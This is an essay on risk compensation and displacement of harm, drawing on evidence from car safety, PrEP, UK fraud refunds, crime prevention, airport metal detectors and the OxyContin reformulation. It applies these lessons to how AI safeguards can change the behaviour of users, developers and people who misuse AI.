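People also need something to gain from taking more risk. Better brakes and stronger engines let a driver arrive sooner. Evans describes an experiment in which drivers waited to cross in front of an oncoming car. A more powerful engine gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it (74%) by accepting smaller gaps. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes. The brakes prevented some types of crash, but other types increased and the total did not change. The added crashes were less severe than those prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm. Drivers have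 less to gain from taking more risk when they wear a seat belt, because it helps only once a crash has begun.

People can also take more risk when they wrongly believe they are protected. Another study in Evans's review compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Drivers hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful. The study did not choose at random which crossings to paint, so the painted ones may also have been on more dangerous roads.

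Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, question whether people have to notice a safeguard for it to make them take more risk. They gave some volunteers a bicycle helmet and others a baseball cap, and told them all that the headgear was only a mount for an eye tracker. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although a helmet could not have made the tasks safer. If the effect is real, a safeguard might make people bolder about risks it does not cover. But laboratory scores may not predict how people ride in traffic, and research on cyclists is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with them.

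### Drugs that prevent HIV

Research on PrEP shows how much it matters whether people know they are protected. US regulators approved the first PrEP drug in 2012, based mainly on three placebo-controlled trials. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) found no sign that participants in one such trial took more sexual risks. But as *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* points out, people in these trials did not know whether they had the drug or whether it worked, so they had little reason to change their behaviour.

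*PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* compares two reviews that also show this difference. One covered 18 studies of various groups, mostly randomised trials, and found no link between PrEP and riskier behaviour. The other covered 16 studies of men who have sex with men in which everyone knew they were taking PrEP. Most of these studies found more sex without condoms, judging by the men's own reports or their rates of other sexually transmitted infections.

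People who know they are protected do not always take more risk. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* found no evidence of risk compensation. Ortblad, Stalter and colleagues (2019), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation*, also found none among heterosexual couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner had HIV. Manguro, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Increased condom use among key populations using oral PrEP in Kenya*, found that condom use rose. PrEP programmes usually involve regular contact with health workers, who may encourage condom use, so the drug's effect on behaviour is hard to separate from the programme's.

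People may also change one habit and keep others. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users at a clinic in Madrid between 2017 and 2019. They used condoms less, but their number of partners and their drug use stayed about the same. They also had very high rates of gonorrhoea and chlamydia, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of this was due to PrEP.

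Condom use, other infections and HIV can move in different directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone uses condoms in 75% of encounters, and that a condom cuts the chance of infection by 80%. The average risk is then 0.4 of what it would be without condoms (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2). The person starts a drug that cuts HIV risk by 90% and gives up condoms entirely:

- HIV risk goes from 0.4 to 0.1, a fall of 75% instead of 90%. The offset is 17%.
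- The risk of other infections goes from 0.4 to 1, because the drug does nothing against them. If condoms protect equally well against these, the risk is now two and a half times as high.

HIV risk would rise only if the drug were less than 60% effective, perhaps because the person often forgot to take it. A rise in gonorrhoea among PrEP users is therefore good evidence that behaviour has changed, but poor evidence that PrEP has failed against HIV. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* describes how doctors first feared that partly effective methods would lead to more HIV, then worried more about other infections and drug resistance as they gained confidence in PrEP.

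Some people on PrEP also change how they consider HIV status when choosing partners, and a calculation based on condoms alone leaves this out. But a modeller can often learn something useful without predicting behaviour. *When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?* (Grant, Mukandavire and colleagues, 2017) examines how far condom use among sex workers in Johannesburg could fall before the decline threatened the benefit of PrEP. The equivalent question for AI is how much more careless users would have to become before a safeguard stopped being worthwhile.

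### Refunds for victims of fraud

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for instance by posing as the person's bank. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's firm and the recipient's firm each paying half. The consultancy Grant Thornton, in *Balancing risk and trust*, listed moral hazard among the unintended consequences an evaluation should look for, since customers with guaranteed refunds have less reason to be careful. As some protection against this, the rule lets firms refuse customers who took too little care and deduct up to £100 from each claim.

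Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found no evidence that customers had become less cautious in the first year. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of care, and the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) also reports a 3% rejection rate over the first 18 months. The value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly among smaller scams.

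This evidence is weaker than it looks. Firms told Frontier Economics that they find the exception for careless customers hard to use even when they think it applies, so carelessness could increase without more rejections. The fall in losses doesn't rule out an increase in carelessness either, because firms were strengthening their fraud controls at the same time. If these controls cut losses by 30% and carelessness raised them by 13%, losses would be 0.7 × 1.13 = 0.79 of the old level, the same 21% fall. The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Some fraud may also have moved to payments that the rule does not cover.

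A large response was unlikely in any case. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed. Average protection also rose only modestly, because many victims already got their money back. Firms reimbursed 54% of losses before the policy and 65% after it, including losses from scams it didn't cover. A fully informed customer would have expected to bear 35% of a loss instead of 46%, on top of the distress of being deceived. One year of data cannot rule out that customers would become less careful if awareness grew.

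Customers could also exploit the rule by inventing a scam and claiming the money. Firms rejected just 0.2% of claims for this reason, although a few suspect that such fraud has increased but cannot prove it.

Moving the cost of fraud to payment firms also gave them a reason to take more care, the reverse of moral hazard. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Part of that difference may be chance, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next. But interviews with the firms also suggest that the rule led them to invest in prevention, an effect that an estimate based only on customers would have missed.

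### Whether users check AI systems less

A user who believes an AI system's answers are safe has less reason to check them. Suppose a chatbot gives misleading answers 10% of the time, and a user checks half of all answers and catches every misleading one she checks. She then accepts a misleading answer 5% of the time. A new safeguard halves the chatbot's error rate to 5%. If she keeps checking half, she accepts a misleading answer 2.5% of the time. If she checks only a fifth, the rate is 4%, so her reduced checking offsets 60% of the safeguard's benefit. If she stops checking, the rate returns to 5% and the whole benefit is offset, though she saves the work of checking.

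Both conditions for an offset seem to hold here. Checking is tedious, so people gain by doing less of it, and a visible safeguard makes them aware that they are protected. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities* predicts something similar for search engines that screen for disease. Users might assume the system would alert them to anything serious, and so put off seeing a doctor. The paper does not measure whether they do, but it argues that the system should warn users when it cannot screen them.

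*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension meant to make people more careful. The extension has a second AI model review each chatbot answer and flag problems such as overconfidence, flattery or invented facts. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of potential harms from AI, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in their behavior.

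This is some evidence against assuming that people who learn about a risk will act on it, but we can learn little from it about risk compensation. The tool displays a message whether or not it finds issues. Users might check less than before when told that it found none, even though the reviewing model also makes mistakes. If they also took more care after a warning, the two effects could cancel out in an average over all answers. With 45 people, a modest effect in either direction would also be easy to miss.

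Researchers could test for risk compensation directly by telling a randomly chosen group of users that a safeguard was screening the chatbot's answers, planting the same errors for everyone, and counting how many each group caught. The test would need to run for months, since people may check carefully at first and relax after a run of good answers. To study misuse, researchers should also plant deliberate attacks, such as a fraudulent payment request in a document that the chatbot summarises, because a test with only factual mistakes could not show whether users had also stopped looking for fraud.

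### Whether developers release sooner

Developers' own policies partly show how safeguards affect the risks they take. OpenAI, for example, considers its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, so a safeguard can allow a release that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The policy is meant to work this way, but when that happens, the release should be compared with a later release or no release, rather than with the same release without the safeguard.

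In the earlier example with 100 attempts a year, the safeguards prevent 1.4 successes a year if the developer would have released the assistant without them. If the developer would not have released it without them, the safeguards lead to 0.2 extra successes a year, because the alternative was no assistant. The release may still be worthwhile for its benefits, but in that case the developer cannot count the 1.4 as harm prevented.

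Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares dangerous AI systems in general to unreliable planes. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, he argues, people would mostly stop flying, so crashes would not be constant. By the same logic, people fly more when planes become safer, and the extra flights offset some of the reduction in danger per flight.

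Competition can strengthen this effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* summarises a 2022 working paper in which Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled it. Companies in the model choose between safety and performance. A breakthrough in safety research makes a system of any given performance safer. Each company can keep the extra safety, or give up some of it for a more capable and riskier system to beat its rivals. In some cases they give up all of it, and the systems they deploy are as dangerous as before.

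The outcome depends on how much the companies already care about safety. If they care little, they may already be pushing performance so far that any further increase is prohibitively expensive, so they can't trade the breakthrough for more performance and it reduces risk. Companies that are holding back for safety's sake can still increase performance, so a small breakthrough may not make anyone safer, but a large enough one takes them to the limit of performance and makes everyone safer. Total risk can also rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind this restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice.

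*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) has a related model in which safety can become more expensive as performance rises. A company that uses a safety gain to raise performance then gives up that gain and also has to pay more for each further bit of safety.

A large offset is possible even without rivals. In *Notes on risk compensation*, a single developer chooses how capable a system to build (C), given the amount of safety work that others have done (S). A more capable system is worth more to the developer if all goes well, but is more likely to cause a catastrophe, which the developer values at zero. The value of having no AI at all is k. Then:

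Chance of avoiding catastrophe = e^(−C/S)

Developer's expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives a best choice of C = S − k, as long as this is above zero. If k is 0, the developer raises C in step with S, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises C from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61% to 47%. If C had stayed at 1, that chance would have risen to 78%. These results depend on the formula chosen for the risk. The essay offers them as a way to think about the problem and does not claim that the effect is large for AI.

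In a comment on the essay, one reader doubted that it applies to AI at present. The reader argued that developers who are already going as fast as they can have no restraint to relax, so safety work just makes their systems safer. The essay's writer agreed that there was little restraint yet, but thought that this could well change as systems became more dangerous. If so, policies that make companies wait for better safeguards would also make it more likely that extra risk-taking offsets the gain in safety, since companies would be holding back models that they could release once they had a new safeguard.

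Regulation can cause a similar problem if it covers only some of the companies involved. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than having no standard. One plausible reason is that the first company leaves safety work to the specialists, who now have to do it anyway. That would be closer to moral hazard than to risk compensation, since someone else would be paying for the safety work. In the model, suitable standards for both the company and the specialists improve both safety and performance.

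All of this is theory. The essay suggests that training on human feedback, by making models more reliable, may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones, but it gives no measurements. Release dates alone cannot show whether this happened, because nobody observes when a company would have released the same model without its safeguards. A company could provide better evidence by recording, before it starts work on a safeguard, which models it would release without that safeguard and when.

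## Displacement to another target, method or tool

Criminologists usually distinguish six kinds of displacement. A burglar who meets better locks on his usual street might:

- try another street (place)
- come back when the residents are on holiday and he has longer to break in (time)
- burgle shops instead of homes (target)
- pose as a gas engineer to get inside (method)
- steal cars instead (type of offence)
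- quit, leaving the street to someone who is better with locks (offender).

Carvalho and Guerra (2025) point out in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* that researchers mostly study the displacement of crime to another place, and much less often to another time. Place hardly matters in AI misuse, because someone refused by one model can switch to another without going anywhere.

The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which places or people that a safeguard does not cover become safer too. If the burglar doesn't know which houses have the new locks, he may avoid the whole neighbourhood. An evaluation that counts only burglaries at the protected houses overstates the benefit if burglars move to the unprotected ones, and understates it if they avoid those too.

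### The choice between moving and giving up

The usual explanation of displacement is that offenders weigh their options:

Value of an option = chance of success × gain − cost

The cost of misuse includes time, money and the risk of punishment. A safeguard either raises this cost or reduces the expected benefit. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), for example, describes defensive measures against terrorism as attempts to raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success. People switch to another target, method or tool when it is still worth more to them than giving up.

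Suppose stealing from cars in one car park is worth £100 a night to a thief, after allowing for his time and the risk of arrest. A second car park is worth £70, and a legal job £50. Security cameras then cut the value of the first car park to £30, so he moves to the second. If the second had been worth only £40, he would have taken the job.

The same calculation also produces diffusion. Suppose the thief has heard about the cameras but doesn't know where they are. He thinks there is an even chance that the second car park has them, which would make stealing there worth nothing to him. The expected value of stealing there falls from £70 to £35, so he takes the job instead, even though the second car park has no cameras.

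Someone who moves has to settle for an option he liked less before, or he would have been using it already. He may therefore offend less often after moving. EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), from the European Crime Prevention Network, expects many offenders who lose an easy target to give up instead of looking for a replacement. But an option that is worse for the offender can also be worse for everyone else, so the number of people who move does not settle how much of the benefit is lost. For that we need three quantities:

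Offset = s × r − d

Here s is the share of prevented acts that reappear in another form, r is the harm of a displaced act relative to a prevented one, and d is the benefit that spreads to others, as a share of the direct benefit. With invented numbers:

| What happens | s | r | d | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the prevented acts move and do the same harm | 50% | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Half move and do a fifth of the harm | 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 10% |
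| 30% move and do four times the harm | 30% | 4 | 0 | 120% |
| 20% move and do the same harm, while neighbours benefit | 20% | 1 | 30% | −10% |

A static forecast assumes an offset of zero. An offset above 100% means the safeguard does more harm than good, and a negative offset means it reduces harm by more than its direct effect. Substitutes can be much less harmful than what they replace. *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* (2024) gives the example of people who swap sugary drinks for low-calorie ones, a change that researchers associate with better heart health.

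### Locks, cameras and police patrols

Situational crime prevention changes places or objects to make crime harder or riskier. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of such projects. Of these, 102 gave some information about displacement or diffusion, and many looked for it in several ways, which made 574 observations in all. The review found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

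The 26% is the share of observations in which displacement appeared, not the share of crime that moved. If 40% of the prevented crime moved in a quarter of projects, and none moved in the rest, the average offset would be 10%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, reports that when displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gains. So a static forecast would have been too optimistic in about a quarter of the observations, though usually still right about whether the project helped. It would have been too pessimistic about as often.

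These figures rest on two reviewers' judgments of whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* offers them only as a general guide. An evaluator who checked only for burglaries on the next street could also have missed burglars who had switched to credit card fraud.

More recent studies of policing have similar findings, with one exception. In Fortaleza, Brazil, police set up 3,423 roadblocks of five or six hours each in 2012 and 2013. They chose the places and times to surprise drivers, not to respond to recent crime, which makes the roadblocks' effect easier to measure. Carvalho and Guerra found that an average roadblock cut violent crime nearby by 35%. Crime rose by 6% just after the police left, as one would expect if some offenders had waited, but two or three days later it was far enough below its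 usual level to cancel out the rise. They found no movement of crime to blocks within 1.5 kilometres. They suggest that the roadblocks' unpredictability may have been crucial, because offenders couldn't tell where or when it was safe.

Carvalho and Guerra also describe a programme in Dallas that reduced violent crime in its target areas by 11% in the first year, with no sign of displacement to other places. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* evaluated the crime projects of the New Deal for Communities, a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods, and found almost no displacement and fairly widespread diffusion of benefit.

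The exception is a large experiment in Bogotá, which Carvalho and Guerra summarise. For eight months, 1,919 street segments received more police patrols, more municipal services such as repairs to street lights, both, or neither. The researchers estimated that about 872 crimes moved to streets within 250 metres. Yet the extra patrols had a negligible effect on crime on the streets that received them, so it is unclear where the 872 crimes came from. The estimate adds up small changes on a great many nearby streets, so small errors in measuring those changes can also add up to a large total.

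Displacement seems more likely when offenders have customers. In an older review of 18 police crackdowns, also described by Carvalho and Guerra, the four studies that found displacement all concerned drug trafficking. A dealer who leaves one corner still has customers, and they have a reason to follow him.

### Metal detectors at airports

A well-known case of displacement to another method began when the US government introduced metal detectors at airports in 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer plane hijackings afterwards. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler wondered what the hijackers had done instead. As Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, they reasoned that terrorist groups, like firms, have limited resources, so when one type of attack requires more resources, they switch to similar ones.

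Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model let the number of attacks of each type depend on earlier attacks of every type, and they looked for shifts when a new policy began. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and seizures of buildings with hostages inside became more common. Incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings. Enders and Sandler concluded that some types of attack are substitutes, so suppressing one encourages another, while others are complements, which rise and fall together.

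A forecast that assumed terrorists would not change tactics would have been right about hijackings but would have missed the effects on other attacks. Kidnappings and assassinations rose, which reduced the benefit, while diplomatic incidents fell, which added to it. Official assessments can also leave out such effects. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works against crime, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, and that rating would be the same even if every hijacker had switched to kidnapping.

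Whether the displaced attacks did more harm than the hijackings would have done depends on how we measure harm. A hijacker may terrify 150 passengers and release them all, whereas a successful assassin always kills someone. Sandler saw the same problem when terrorists later shifted from attacking buildings to attacking people. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), he concluded that the shift may have led to fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

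Substitution is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Metal detectors were introduced only once, in a decade when much else about terrorism was changing, and nobody can observe how that decade would have gone without them. Public Safety Canada, a government department, summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The review accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but said only that they may also shift terrorists to other attacks.

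### The new OxyContin pill

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. Each pill holds a large dose that the body absorbs over 12 hours, but people could crush the original pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original and replaced it with a version that turned gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed their pills as directed got the same pain relief as before. AI developers hope for safeguards like this, which obstruct misuse without affecting ordinary users.

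The reformulation of OxyContin reduced self-reported misuse of the drug by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. A static forecast would have predicted fewer deaths from OxyContin and no change in deaths from other drugs. But deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same four years.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states to find out whether the new pill had caused this. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common, as expected if the new pill was the cause. For each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, OxyContin misuse fell by a further 0.8 points and heroin deaths rose by a further 2.5 per 100,000. This works out to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for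 each point of misuse that the new pill removed. Before the change, heroin deaths had been almost unrelated to OxyContin misuse.

The heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21% if no state had been exposed to the new pill, which makes the pill responsible for up to 80% of the increase. This is an extrapolation, because every state had some OxyContin misuse and was therefore exposed. Alpert and colleagues also found no net fall in overdose deaths from all drugs.

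Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found in monthly data that heroin deaths turned sharply upwards in September 2010, one month after the switch. Shipments of oxycodone stopped growing at about the same time, while none of the seven other opioids they checked showed a similar break. They also divided states into four groups by how much oxycodone people had used before the switch and how many had died from heroin, which they took as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. After the switch, deaths from heroin and other opioids combined grew more slowly in three of the groups. They grew slightly faster in the fourth, where oxycodone use and heroin deaths had both been high. The new pill may therefore have saved lives where heroin was hard to find.

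The benefit can disappear even if only a minority of people switch. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an overdose in a given year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin. If 1,000 people stop misusing painkillers, a static forecast would be 1.5 fewer deaths a year. But if 300 of them take up heroin, 1.5 of those 300 will die of an overdose each year, and the offset is 100% even though the other 700 gave up opioids altogether. In one survey of people in treatment for opioid misuse, which both research teams cite, about a third of respondents had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third had switched to heroin. At the same death rates, this 23% of the whole group would produce an offset of 77%. However, people in treatment are probably more dependent than other users, and so more likely to switch.

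Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found that the harm grew over time. They estimate that the new pill added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, an increase of 14%, and 11.6 in 2017, when it more than doubled the death rate. They argue that former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, and that dealers met the demand by mixing in fentanyl, a cheap and much stronger opioid. Deaths from cocaine mixed with opioids also rose in the most affected states, so some of the victims may never have used OxyContin.

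Powell and Pacula found no fall in the number of people entering treatment for the first time, and so no sign that the new pill was preventing new addictions. Their figure for 2017 is less certain than the one for 2013, because it assumes that overdose deaths would have started to decline without the new pill. Still, the size of the offset depends on when it is measured. An evaluation in 2013 would have found that the new pill had little effect on overall deaths, while the same evaluation in 2017 would have found that it had greatly increased them.

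### The dispute over where OxyContin users went

Other researchers think that studies of displacement should have looked at generic oxycodone instead of heroin. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, used records of every pain pill sold in the United States from 2006 to 2014. OxyContin made up 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% when pills are weighted by strength. Most of the rest were generic pills that people could still crush. Zhang and Guth estimate that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in places where OxyContin misuse had been common. If a generic dose does the same harm as a dose of the original OxyContin, the offset is also 68%.

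They also found that heroin deaths later rose in areas with high use of generic oxycodone, but not in areas with high use of OxyContin. When they left generics out of the analysis, they reproduced the earlier result. In their view, the new pill had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or other opioids.

*Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this with data from West Virginia. The researchers tested which date best explained the shift from prescription to illegal opioids in 9,419 overdose deaths. The peak in pills shipped to the state, in the third quarter of 2011, fitted better than the arrival of the new OxyContin a year earlier. But when they measured shipments by strength instead of number of pills, the peak came at the end of 2012 and fitted worse than the new OxyContin. A time series from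 one state cannot establish which event caused the shift.

Some evidence also supports the heroin explanation. If the cause had been a general loss of access to painkillers, heroin deaths should have risen most in states with high misuse of painkillers of all kinds. Alpert and colleagues found that only OxyContin misuse predicted the rise. However, they did not test generic oxycodone separately, and Zhang and Guth consider that drug decisive.

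Both sides agree that many people moved to another drug and that the new pill did not reduce overdose deaths. They disagree about which drug people moved to, which matters a great deal for the next safeguard. If most people moved to generic pills, regulators could have prevented much of the displacement by making all oxycodone hard to crush at the same time. But if those people would then have moved to heroin, the wider safeguard could have made things worse.

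People could also still swallow too many of the new pills. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (2025), a study of the Canadian debate over such pills, notes that most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve injecting or snorting drugs made to be swallowed. A forecast that applied the fall in crushing to all opioid deaths would have overestimated the number of deaths prevented, even if nobody had switched to another drug.

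### Chip cards and the growth of online shopping

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase and is far harder to copy, but it does nothing when a customer types the card number into a website. After banks introduced chips, counterfeit-card fraud fell, while card-not-present fraud, which takes place mainly online and by telephone, grew.

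This looks like displacement, but people were also starting to do more of their shopping online, which would have increased online fraud anyway. Invented numbers show how much this matters:

| | Before chips | After chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit-card fraud | £100 million | £40 million |
| Online fraud | £50 million | £110 million |
| Total fraud | £150 million | £150 million |
| Online sales | £10 billion | £20 billion |

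Counterfeit fraud has fallen by £60 million and online fraud has risen by £60 million, but most of the online rise happened because online sales doubled. At the old rate of £5 of fraud per £1,000 of sales, online fraud would have reached £100 million without any displacement. That leaves only £10 million unexplained, which offsets 17% of the fall in counterfeit fraud. A static forecast that allowed for the growth in sales would have predicted total fraud of £140 million, which is much closer to the truth than a newspaper report that criminals had simply moved online.

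The answer depends on what one assumes the fraud rate would have been without displacement. If online shops were getting better at spotting stolen cards, so that the rate would otherwise have fallen to £4 per £1,000, then £30 million of the online fraud was displacement and the offset was 50%. If thieves were getting better at stealing card numbers, and the rate would have risen to £5.50 anyway, there was no displacement.

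Researchers can test whether chip cards displaced fraud to online shopping by comparing countries that introduced chips at different times. If online fraud per £1,000 of sales jumps in each country soon after it introduces chips, displacement is a good explanation. If it rises everywhere in the same year, the cause is probably something else. The comparison is imperfect because criminals can also copy the stripe of a British card and use it in a country where shops still accept stripes. The harm per pound is easy to compare in this case, since losing £100 online is about as bad as losing £100 to a counterfeit card, although the loss may fall on a shop instead of a bank.

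### Why displacement is hard to measure

Displaced harm tends to occur where nobody is measuring it. Suppose a project prevents 100 burglaries a year in one district, but 50 of them move elsewhere. If all 50 move to an adjoining district that normally has 200 a year, burglary there rises by 25%, and the police will notice. If they scatter across a city with 20,000 a year, the rise is 0.25%, far smaller than the ordinary variation between years. Displacement offsets half the benefit in both cases, but an evaluator would probably report it only in the first. Measuring a larger area around the project captures more of the displaced crime but makes it harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

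Complete displacement is no easier to show. Evans and colleagues write that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. But they found no statistically clear change in the national trend of combined deaths, which is compatible with an offset of 100% or one somewhat higher or lower. Alpert and colleagues' comparison of states also produced imprecise estimates for total overdose deaths.

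Displacement can make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose two towns each have 100 burglaries a year. One installs cameras, and 20 of its burglaries move to the other, so the towns now have 80 and 120. An evaluator who uses the second town as a comparison will conclude that the cameras prevented 40 burglaries, when they prevented none. Displacement can also make harm look smaller than it is. Powell and Pacula point out that illegal drug markets that grew in heavily affected states may have spread into less affected ones, which would have narrowed the gap between the states and made their estimate of the harm too low.

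Whether researchers can detect displacement depends as much on the categories in official records as on the geographic area they study. Death certificates do not distinguish OxyContin from generic oxycodone, and the main national survey of drug use recorded past-year use of OxyContin by name but not of the generic version. A researcher using only these sources could have seen people giving up OxyContin and people dying from heroin, but would have had trouble seeing whether people used generic oxycodone in between.

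Similarly, an AI developer cannot tell from its logs whether people gave up or moved to another model. Like the town with the cameras, it may even count the people it drove away as evidence of success if it compares itself with a rival whose misuse has gone up.

It helps to list the likely substitutes before a safeguard starts and to begin collecting data on them immediately, because nobody can get a baseline later. Zhang and Guth could examine generic oxycodone only because the US government had already been recording every sale. Those records became public only in 2019, nine years after the new pill was introduced, when *The Washington Post* won a court order to release them.

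## Selective partnering, or choosing whom to work with

A burglar can become more dangerous by finding a better partner, even while keeping to the same street and methods. Epidemiologists have studied partner choice most closely, because the spread of a sexually transmitted disease depends on who pairs with whom as well as how often.

### Why the pool gets riskier when cautious people leave

In *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, Kremer (1996) argued that caution can make a pool of partners more dangerous. When HIV becomes more common, people with few partners have a reason to cut back. If people with many partners cut back proportionally less, they make up more of the pool, and a random partner is more likely to have HIV.

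Suppose 90 cautious people have one partner each, and 2% of them have HIV. Another 10 people are more active, with nine partners each, and 30% of them have HIV. Each group accounts for 90 of the 180 places in the pool, so the chance that a random partner has HIV is:

(90 × 2% + 90 × 30%) ÷ 180 = 16%

If the cautious people halve their contacts and the active people change nothing, the chance becomes:

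(45 × 2% + 90 × 30%) ÷ 135 = 20.7%

Only the mix of people looking for partners has changed, not anyone's health. Each cautious person halves their contacts, but their risk falls by 35% rather than 50%. An active person who still finds nine partners runs 29% more risk than before. Across everyone without HIV, encounters with partners who have it fall by 8.5%. A forecast that assumed the share of the pool with HIV would stay at 16% would have predicted a fall of 29%, so the change in the pool offsets 71% of the expected benefit.

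*When Self-Protection Backfires* (2026) finds a weaker effect of the same kind in a model where addiction spreads through social contact. When people who are not addicted cut their contacts by 40%, their risk falls by only 33%.

Heinsalu (2019), in *When abstinence increases prevalence*, uses Kremer's model, which also suggests why active people might cut back less. Each person chooses the number of partners, i, with the highest payoff:

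Payoff = θi − ψi² − Wi

A person's best number of partners is i = (θ − W) ÷ 2ψ, where θ is how much the person wants partners, ψ is how quickly extra partners lose their appeal, and W is the chance that a random partner has HIV. The units are chosen so that the expected harm from one infected partner is 1. A rise in W therefore reduces everyone's number of partners by the same amount, which is a larger share for those who had few. If everyone in the example gave up half a partner, the cautious would lose half their contacts and the active one-eighteenth, and W would rise to 20.3%. That gives cautious people a reason to cut back again. In some cases the same population can settle in either of two states, one with cautious people still in the pool and one with all of them gone.

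Some evidence suggests that active people do respond less. Heinsalu cites research on gay men in San Francisco during the AIDS outbreak of 1982 to 1984. Their average number of partners fell by a third, but the numbers became more spread out and more skewed, as one would expect if the most active men had cut back least.

Kremer also thought that very sexually active people might become fatalistic, since someone who believes he has already caught HIV has little to gain from caution. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, tested this in 70 villages in southern Malawi, where people greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. In half the villages, interviewers told people the true risk, which is about 10% per year of regular unprotected sex with an infected partner. Sexual activity rose slightly on average, which fits risk compensation, but it fell by nearly 50% among the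 tenth of people who had thought the risk highest. The experiment supports the idea of fatalism, though it did not measure effects on the pool of partners or the spread of HIV.

It is less certain whether caution can raise the number of infections in the long run. Kremer's earlier paper, *Can Having Fewer Partners Increase Prevalence of Aids?*, gave preliminary calculations in which most people already had so few partners that further cuts would increase HIV in the long run. *The effect of changing sexual activity on HIV prevalence* (Kremer and Morcom, 1998) developed the argument. As Heinsalu points out, both papers take people's rates of partner change as given, so they are themselves static in that respect. Trials of abstinence programmes provide little support either way. Heinsalu cites a review of 13 trials with 15,940 young Americans, in which most programmes had no effect and one increased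 sexually transmitted infections.

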